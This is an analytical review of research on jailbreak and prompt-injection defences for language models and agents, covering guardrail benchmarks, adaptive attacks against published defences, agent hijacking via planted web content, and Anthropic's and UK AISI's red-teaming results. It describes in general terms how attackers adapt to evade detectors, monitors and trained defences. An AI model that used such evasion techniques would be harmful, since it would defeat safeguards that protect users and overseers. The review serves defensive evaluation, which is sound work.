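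The most effective defence in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests was a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, which read each answer and blocked the harmful ones. Because this defence was external, its success is poor evidence for their conclusion that a model's own refusals protect it better than external filters. The results support a narrower conclusion, that for these prompts reading the answer worked better than matching phrases in the question.

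These results also cannot show how much any defence helped, because the undefended models received different and mostly simpler prompts. One undefended model, Qwen3-4B, produced no harmful answers to 73 jailbreaks only because it completed no answers at all. The researchers did not send harmless prompts through the defences, so the winning defence's false positive rate is unknown.

### Prompt rules for an assistant with a web tool

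In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) scored a model's actions rather than its text, which is what a jailbreak grid scores. They built a concert-ticket website with an assistant that could fetch any web address, including administrative pages closed to outsiders. In four direct scenarios, the attacker tried through the chat window to make the assistant probe the server, read user records or delete data. The researchers ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models.

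Without protective rules, Llama 3.3 obeyed the attacker's instructions in all 40 trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. No direct attack succeeded on any model once the system prompt included a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others.

In the indirect scenario, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and the assistant read them when an ordinary user asked about the event. GPT-oss was hijacked in five of ten trials without the rules and in none with them, but Llama 3.3 went from six hijacks to ten. The other five models resisted the attack with and without the rules.

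For the version with rules, the researchers also extended the planted review to claim that the list of permitted addresses had been updated, so the results don't show whether the rules themselves made Llama more vulnerable. The ten trials also took place in one conversation, where each reply could influence the next. Still, the ten successes show that listing permitted addresses in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will use only those addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend checking addresses in the application's code instead.

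### Delay, memory and false alarms

*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested nine guardrails in 13 set-ups against nine jailbreaks, and measured the guardrails' drawbacks as well as how well they stopped attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate without a guardrail was 23.7%. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reduced this to 13.5% when it checked the input. SmoothLLM raised it to 30.3%, mainly because the success rate of one multi-message attack rose from 23% to 89%.

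Three of the nine attacks generated new prompts as they ran, and one of these succeeded on 92% of requests despite GuardReasoner. The other six used fixed prompts, and their average success rate was only 10% without a guardrail and 4% with GuardReasoner. Because the model already resisted most of the fixed attacks, these results do little to distinguish a good guardrail from a mediocre one.

A low attack success rate can also come from the model's own refusals rather than the guardrail. PromptGuard let through all 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali, yet only 4.4% of them succeeded, the same share as with no guardrail. To expose such cases, Wang and colleagues report both the guardrail's own verdicts and how many attacks get past the guardrail and the model's refusals combined.

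The combined score gives equal weight to attack success, attacks passed, delay, memory and false positives. PromptGuard came first. GuardReasoner on the input had the lowest attack success rate but came last of the 13 because it was slow and needed a lot of memory. A company with spare processors would weight these measurements differently and get another ranking. Two other grids report similar trade-offs between safety and computing resources: *PandaGuard* (2025), which covers 49 models, and *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests six guardrails on models that control a physical or simulated body.

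False positives matter more in ordinary use than in a grid, because a grid contains far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The filter catches 99 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in every 102 flagged requests is an attack. The developers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01% for half the flagged requests to be attacks.

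Few grids contain enough harmless prompts to measure a rate this low. Niloy and Rahaman tested each of three defences on ten harmless prompts and saw no wrongful blocks, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Even if a defence blocked none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in the example.

The rate of false alarms also depends on which harmless prompts are used. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second model to screen each request, wrongly flagged 22% of a collection of harmless prompts written to look harmful. On ordinary instructions, the highest rate among Wang and colleagues' 13 set-ups was 8.3%. The 22% figure would be a poor forecast for an office assistant whose users mostly ask about delivery dates.

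### Whether two layers multiply

Every defence misses some attacks, so developers often add a second. Suppose each of two layers stops 90% of attacks on its own. Of 1,000 attacks, the first layer lets 100 through. If the second also stops 90% of those 100, ten get through, or 1% of the original number. If both layers miss the same attacks, all 100 get through.

Luo and Han's measurements fall between these extremes. One pair of classifiers on the input reduced the attack success rate by 82.3%, and another pair on the output reduced it by 83.7%. If the two pairs failed independently, using both would leave 17.7% × 16.3% = 2.9% of the original attack success rate. In fact 5.4% remained, nearly twice as much.

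Most of the excess came from one attack. The fixed disguise jailbroke Vicuna on 19% of requests with the input pair and 56% with the output pair. If the two pairs failed independently, the rate with both would be about 11%. It was 20%, so adding the output pair to the input pair gave no extra protection. For the disguises written by a model, by contrast, the separate rates were 48% and 11%, and the combined rate was 4%, slightly below the 6% that independence would predict. Two layers help most when one catches what the other tends to miss, and developers can learn whether it does only by testing them together.

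The rates count requests jailbroken within many tries, so they do not translate directly into the chance of stopping one attempt. In five of the ten pairings of attack and model, the rate was slightly higher with both layers than with the input pair alone. Adding a check should not be able to raise the rate, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The two-layer combination lowered a measure of answer quality by 7.8% and added about half a second per answer. With a safety reminder and a third output classifier added, the combination cut attack success by 97.4% and delayed each answer by 2.2 seconds. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two-layer version cut attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%. It also rejected 8.0% and 7.2% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to be close to the limit of what is allowed.

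### AgentDojo and the ageing of stored attacks

For agents, the best-known fixed test is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent tools in four simulated settings: an office, a chat workspace, a bank and a travel agency. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and each setting has its own set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. AgentDojo plants an injection in data the agent will read during its task. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases.

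Code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account, so the result does not depend on a judge's reading of the agent's answer. The test records how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it completes the task under attack, and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. A defence that prevents hijacks by making the agent useless therefore scores badly on the first two measures.

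A standard run of the 629 cases wraps every goal in the same template, so a filter that recognises the template, or a model trained to ignore it, can defeat nearly all of the attacks at once. The standard templates have been public since 2024, so a near-zero score may reflect familiarity with them. Such a score may not hold once an attacker adapts, as Nasr and colleagues found with the sandwich defence.

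Stored jailbreaks lose effectiveness in the same way. One template in Luo and Han's collection, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, worked on 99% of requests to Vicuna and on none to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Those two models answered a few of the same requests without the template, so it had become less effective than asking directly. Chu and colleagues retested GPT-3.5 every two weeks and found that most of their attacks weakened after a single update. Anyone who first tested a defence after that update could have wrongly credited the defence with the improvement.

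A failure on a fixed list of attacks is stronger evidence than a pass. A failure shows that the defence can be bypassed, even by attacks written without any knowledge of it. A pass shows only that the defence stops those particular attacks, which is still useful because anyone can copy a published prompt. The attack success rate holds only until someone writes a new attack, and it does not measure how hard that would be. The false positive rate stays accurate for longer because harmless users do not reword their requests to defeat a filter. If it was measured on representative traffic, it remains a fair forecast until the traffic or the filter changes.

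## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the 12 defences.

### How the attackers adapted

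The attackers tried a text, scored how close it came to succeeding, and revised their best attempts. Some attackers were people, and the rest were programs of three kinds. The first kind used the target model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. The second trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that scored well. The third ran a search in which one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10.

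For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They tested jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and most injection defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The search program was allowed up to 800 queries per case. An injection attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task, even if it also finished the user's.

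They checked the successful attacks by hand because an automatic score can reward the wrong thing. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited a tendency of language models and was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ.

### Results for the 12 defences

Where the table gives a change, the first figure is for fixed attacks and the second for attacks that adapted:

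| Defence | Category | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and sandwich | Prompt guidelines | Search | From as low as 1% to above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt guidelines | Model internals; reinforcement learning | 96%; 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Adversarial training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Adversarial training | Reinforcement learning | Every case tried |
| Meta SecAlign | Adversarial training | Search | From 2% to 96% |
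| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Content filtering | Search | From 15–28% to 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Content filtering | Search | From 0% to 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Content filtering | Reinforcement learning | Every case tried |
| MELON | Response monitoring | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Much of the almost complete protection that spotlighting and the sandwich seem to have lost was not due to them. The 1% attack success rate comes from a test that added spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without spotlighting, the same fixed attack succeeded against that model in only 5% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in 30% of cases with no defence, 28% with spotlighting and 21% with the sandwich.

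The trained models mostly failed by obeying text that imitated a message from the system. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can outweigh its real label. The detectors struggled because many successful injections read like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of harmless mail.

The results by model show how long the search took and what each defence cost in ordinary use. The median number of queries covers only the cases in which the search succeeded:

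| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Attack success (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Median queries (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Attack success (GPT-5 Mini) | Median queries (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Sandwich | 73% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
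| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best detector, PIGuard, raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack from 13 to 46, which a program can still send easily. It also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its modest resistance if its developers tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate.

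GPT-5 Mini did better than the headline figures suggest. The fixed attack never succeeded on it, even without a defence. Spotlighting appeared to reduce the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that prompt guidelines add no robustness, although they ran only one search per case and results varied a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

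### Two defences that rely on a secret

MELON and Data Sentinel each run a test that the attacker supposedly does not know about. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If the office assistant tries to forward the contract in both runs, the instruction must have come from the email, so MELON blocks the action.

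MELON works only if an injection has the same effect in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the search program reached a 76% success rate without any information about MELON, because it found injections by chance that worked only when the user's request was present. When the researchers gave it a full description of the defence, it searched for such injections directly and reached 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by at most 19 percentage points, and that protection ended when MELON's designers published their paper.

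Data Sentinel asks a specially trained model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the text stops the model from repeating the key, the system rejects the text. Its designers tested it against some adaptive attacks and reported that it caught almost all of them. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to find texts that passed this check but still switched the main model to a different task, for example from judging the mood of a message to deciding whether it was spam. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

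The attacker's scores against Data Sentinel stayed low early in training, then jumped once it found a few partial successes to build on. A tester with a smaller budget might have stopped before the jump and concluded that the defence worked.

### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Together they beat every challenge. Their submissions included 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on the sandwich and 69 on MELON.

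For five of the defences, the organisers ran the same challenge with and without the defence and did not tell participants which was which. MELON lowered the share of successful submissions on five of six models, from 11.1% to 0.4% in the best case. With spotlighting, the share was higher on four of six models, rising from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. The contest paid for the shortest working text, so people who had found one probably kept resubmitting shorter versions, which would raise the share. Each defence was also tested on only one pairing of user task and attacker task. Still, the drop with MELON is large enough to suggest that it made attackers work harder.

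People and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For every combination, at least one person in the group succeeded, while a single run of the program succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. A developer can therefore learn a lot from an automated attack, but its failure does not prove that people would fail too.

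### How far these figures reach

The study tested whether each defence could be broken. The researchers deliberately gave the attackers large budgets and, for the detectors, also showed them the confidence score and verdict after every attempt, which an outsider who emails the office assistant would not see. The study did not measure how much money or working time an attack takes, so the number of queries is the nearest substitute.

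Readers cannot use the figures to rank the 12 defences, because the test cases and attacks differed. PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100% come from different kinds of attacker with different goals. The study also left out defences such as CaMeL that set a plan before reading untrusted text, because an injection would always fail against them in most of the chosen test cases.

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors easy to install and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers as one part of a larger defence, and do not advise developers to abandon them.

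### Attackers with more access and with less

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), assumed an even stronger attacker, with full access to the agent and its defence. It tested eight defences on two small open models, using 100 cases. Half the cases aimed to steal data and half to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment. The defences were two detectors, a perplexity filter, a warning, delimiters, sandwich prompting, paraphrasing and adversarial training.

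Without a defence, the original prompt injections succeeded in 56% of cases on an agent built on Vicuna and 9% on one built on Llama 3. Adversarial training lowered Vicuna's rate to 12%. Once the attacker adapted to the defences, the success rate exceeded 50% for every combination of agent and defence tested. A detector that had caught 61% of the original injections caught 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 3.

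Zhan and colleagues computed a separate attack text for each case, which requires the model's parameters and the exact request. The outsider who emails the office assistant has neither. They did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks, and they tracked only the agent's next one or two actions. Their result is best read as a warning about open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

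By contrast, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker very little information. The attack program receives only whether an injection worked, not which defence is present or what the user asked for. It analyses why earlier texts failed, writes a new one, and repeats this six times. Each text has to work across several user requests that lead the agent to read the same document, as a planted hotel review would.

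Even this attacker found much of what the fixed tests had missed. On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections from documents, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Attackers can therefore get past detectors without the detailed feedback used by Nasr and colleagues, though it probably helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%, so the result also depends heavily on which model the detector protects.

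Results also depend on which adaptive attack is used. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of trials as their own. The best of the four succeeded against DataFilter in 5.7% of cases, compared with 33.4% for theirs. A developer who tested DataFilter with one of the earlier attacks would have judged it much more favourably, even though the test was adaptive.

### Why vague requests are easier to hijack

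Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests by how much they left unspecified. Some requests specify every detail of the action, such as changing an address to a stated street. Others name the action but leave details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The vaguest leave even the action to the document, such as doing everything on a to-do list.

With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the vaguest requests to GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack in all three groups. When the attacker adapted, the attack succeeded on 54.2% of the vaguest requests and 17.3% of the fully specified ones.

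A detector looks for text that reads like an instruction. If a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, the list itself consists of instructions, so an injection can pass as one more item. An employee who asks the office assistant for a delivery date is therefore safer than one who tells it to deal with whatever the supplier wants. Testers who use only precise requests will overestimate how well a detector protects an assistant whose users often make open-ended ones.

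Rules on actions did not show this pattern. Progent limits tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, DRIFT plans the permitted steps in advance, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace it to the user. All three held the attacker's success rate to 11% or less for each kind of request. For many of the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read information, so the injected action was unavailable however the attacker worded the instruction.

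### Training against renewed attacks

The failures of StruQ, Circuit Breakers and Meta SecAlign leave open whether adversarial training could work if developers kept updating the attacks used in training. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, adversarial training produced lasting resistance only when researchers searched for new attacks during training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* makes the main case for doing something similar with language models.

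Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The simulated attacker doesn't know the private data in the conversation or exactly what the user will ask, so it refines one text on invented examples. An attack succeeds only if the model produces a tool call that sends out the private data in the right format. Google's researchers focus on texts that work in many conversations because an attacker could easily send the same one to many users.

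In these tests, small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well on fixed tests. More capable models were sometimes easier to hijack, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow the attacker's instructions better. Developers therefore can't rely on better models alone to stop these attacks.

The researchers found that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. This contradicts the common view that such training always damages a model, a view supported by the repetitive model that Jain and colleagues produced. The Gemini researchers still consider training insufficient on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend defences at every layer of the system. They tested the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products, so the results do not measure the risk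 to users of those products.

### More attacks can make worse training data

Renewing the attacks helps only if the new ones differ from the old. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that generate injections for training, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each set of injections and tested those copies against three unfamiliar attacks.

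They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with two training methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other had the model imitate recorded examples of correct behaviour. For each trained model, the table gives the number of 40 test cases hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's set | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
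|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

Zorz (2026) reported the study in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, under a summary stating that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. That is true only compared with agents trained on the smaller set, not with untrained ones. The evidence is also weaker than "three of four tests" suggests, because three of the four differences amount to one or two cases, and for Llama the larger set contained only 7% more injections. The finding depends mostly on the top row. Zorz also notes that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates describe known weak spots.

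The proposed explanation is more convincing than the count. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in new words, and a model trained on thousands of rewordings learns to resist only that trick. Both programs' measures to encourage variety respond to differences in wording. He et al. built a program that instead earns a reward for working attacks that use a new kind of trick. It produced the largest set for Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 injections, yet the models trained on it were the hardest to hijack. With reinforcement learning, the worst result for Qwen3-4B fell to 8 cases in 40. So a larger set is not harmful if it is also more varied.

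Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, cite further evidence that narrow training can backfire. In one experiment, researchers added injections built around just two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In another case, Anthropic trained early versions of a Claude model to recognise injections in tool results, which made those versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

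Training can also make attacks succeed less often by making an agent less capable. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate recorded examples from RL-Hammer's set, attacks succeeded in only 6 of 40 cases, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 15%. Their full method, also called PIPETTE, avoids this loss by training the model to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and by giving feedback on individual words instead of only on the final outcome. Llama then completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

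### Which newer defences have held

PIPETTE's own test results are good. He and colleagues used two search programs, each with about 250 attempts per case, on 40 cases:

| Model | Defence | Attack success, weaker search | Attack success, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
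| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD, another training method | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction ranking | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The row for Meta SecAlign is a reason for caution. It lists an attack success rate of 12.5%, but Nasr and colleagues measured 96%. They attacked a larger version of the model, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and allowed up to 800 queries. He and colleagues used an attacker model with only four billion parameters. It could learn from its failures but was told nothing about PIPETTE, and knowing the defence's design raised the success rate against MELON by up to 19 points. PIPETTE has not yet been tested against an attacker as strong as the one Nasr and colleagues used on Meta SecAlign.

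Separating these causes would take tests that change one thing at a time. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) presents an adaptive method of this kind, based on a study of 14 models.

Some recent defences still rest on benchmark results and a proof. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, report near-zero attack success on AgentDojo and on DoomArena, another set of agent tests. Before an important tool call, their system removes the user's request and each retrieved passage in turn and measures how much less likely the call becomes. If a passage matters more than the request, another model cleans that passage and the agent decides again. The chance that an attack succeeds during a task of *T* steps is at most

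*T* × *m* × exp(−(β + γ))

Here *m* is the number of harmful actions available, β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when no untrusted text is present, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text still favours it. With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%, but if β + γ falls to 3, the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that cleaning works, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

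Rules on actions have the best record so far in tests by people who did not design them. In *AutoDojo*, adapting barely helped the attacker against Progent, where the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 7.7%, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Neither defence shares authors with the paper. ROPE and DRIFT also resisted the attacks, but two *AutoDojo* researchers had helped develop both. CaMeL reduced usefulness on ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of five models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most seven points on any of the three main models.

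Damianakis and Psounis, who built none of these systems, took injections that had worked on an undefended Qwen3.6-35B and sent each one once to the same model behind a defence. Across 351 cases, 7.7% of the injections still worked with Progent, 8.3% with ROPE and 2.6% with DRIFT. They did not adjust the injections to the defences, so an attacker who did would probably do better. The three defences lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 to 32 percentage points, and the drops for Progent and ROPE were much larger than in *AutoDojo*.

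Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic trained to resist injections, has the strongest independent result of any model without an added defence. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attack programs against it, and none succeeded in more than 6 of 97 AgentDojo cases. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded in 4 cases, so adapting helped the attackers little. One of the same programs succeeded in 84% of cases against Qwen3.6-35B, so the attacks were not weak. All four attacks were automated, though, and human attackers had beaten every challenge in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

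Even a long automated search can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36% of cases. The general attacker could have used those techniques too, but it had used its attempts on others.

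## Prize contests and expert red-teaming

People in Nasr and colleagues' contest found attacks that a single run of the search program had missed. Larger contests and expert red teams, which attack a system with its developer's permission, provide more evidence of this kind. Many people with different habits attack the same target, prize money gives them a reason to persist, and the organisers can count hours and attempts as well as successes.

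A contest's results depend on its rules and on who enters. Volunteers are probably more skilled than ordinary users, but criminals with working attacks have reasons to keep them secret. If a mediocre success earns the full prize, an entrant may stop there. The success rate per attempt also depends on how many beginners take part, so the time to the first success is often more informative.

### Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak

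Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters trained on data generated from written rules, have the strongest published results of any content filter against jailbreaks. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an employee who asks the office assistant for malicious code would face only the model's own refusals.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. They define a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably gets highly detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They reason that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

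Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. A grading program compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as those did. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They adjusted this estimate using participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

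None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the best participant had six across all their reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since the hardest was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting the grading rather than the classifiers, so the answers in those reports were probably less useful than their scores imply.

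Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of little use to an attacker who must complete a long process. Suppose the process has ten steps, each needing a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). They offer a fuller version of this model as an illustration. The real chance would be higher if the attacker could keep trying or find the missing steps elsewhere.

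The prototype that survived the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons and did not go through this bounty. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. With rules for the bounty's wider range of weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

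Replaying a sample of prompts from the bounty gave another measure of what the classifiers add:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first two rates are low because participants often changed what they were asking for while trying to get past the classifiers, so even an unguarded model gave few of the details the graders wanted. As a result, 14% of one set of attacks succeeded against a safety-trained model without classifiers, compared with 86% of another set.

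### The public demonstration

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It announced cash prizes on the third day. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Four participants passed all eight questions, all of them in the last two days of the seven-day contest. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. An earlier bounty of similar size had found no universal jailbreak, so a filter that survives one contest may still fail in the next.

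Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. Attackers could have each answer graded immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and used what it found to retrain them.

### The 2026 successor

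Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in further bounties. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
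|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

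However, the counts are small. If the final system were as weak as the first design, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the three newer designs together is stronger, since attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. All three judge the answer together with the question, so that change is better supported than the probe.

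The rules also changed between bounties. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. The designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues believe the classifier matters much more than the model it protects.

They also report that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort, although bounty hunters had found none in more than half a million attempts. Finding no universal jailbreak for the final system, in about a third as many attempts, is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

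Getting past a filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasive attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The attacker may therefore get bad advice, although the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

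### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models and records how long its experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers systems released up to October 2025, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of its red team, adds comparisons between topics. The think tank CNAS (2026) and the security company Penligent cover 2026, and Penligent draws on OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6.

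| Test | Expert time to a jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
| Leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| One system, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same system, other harmful topics | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Within 6 hours | CNAS |
| Claude Fable 5, single-turn conversations | Within hours | CNAS |
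| Claude Fable 5, work as an agent | Within days | CNAS |
| GPT-5.6 before release, cyberattacks | Some within hours | Penligent |

The first two rows show a roughly fortyfold increase in the time experts needed, but they compare different kinds of work. The experts took ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the earlier system, while they had to invent their own for the later one. Still, the old attack was no longer enough, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a new one.

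The 2026 figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The GPT-5.5 test concerned hacking, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks with tools. The drop from seven hours for biology to six for hacking does not show that safeguards have weakened. Companies have put much of their effort into biological topics, where safeguards also risk blocking fewer legitimate requests.

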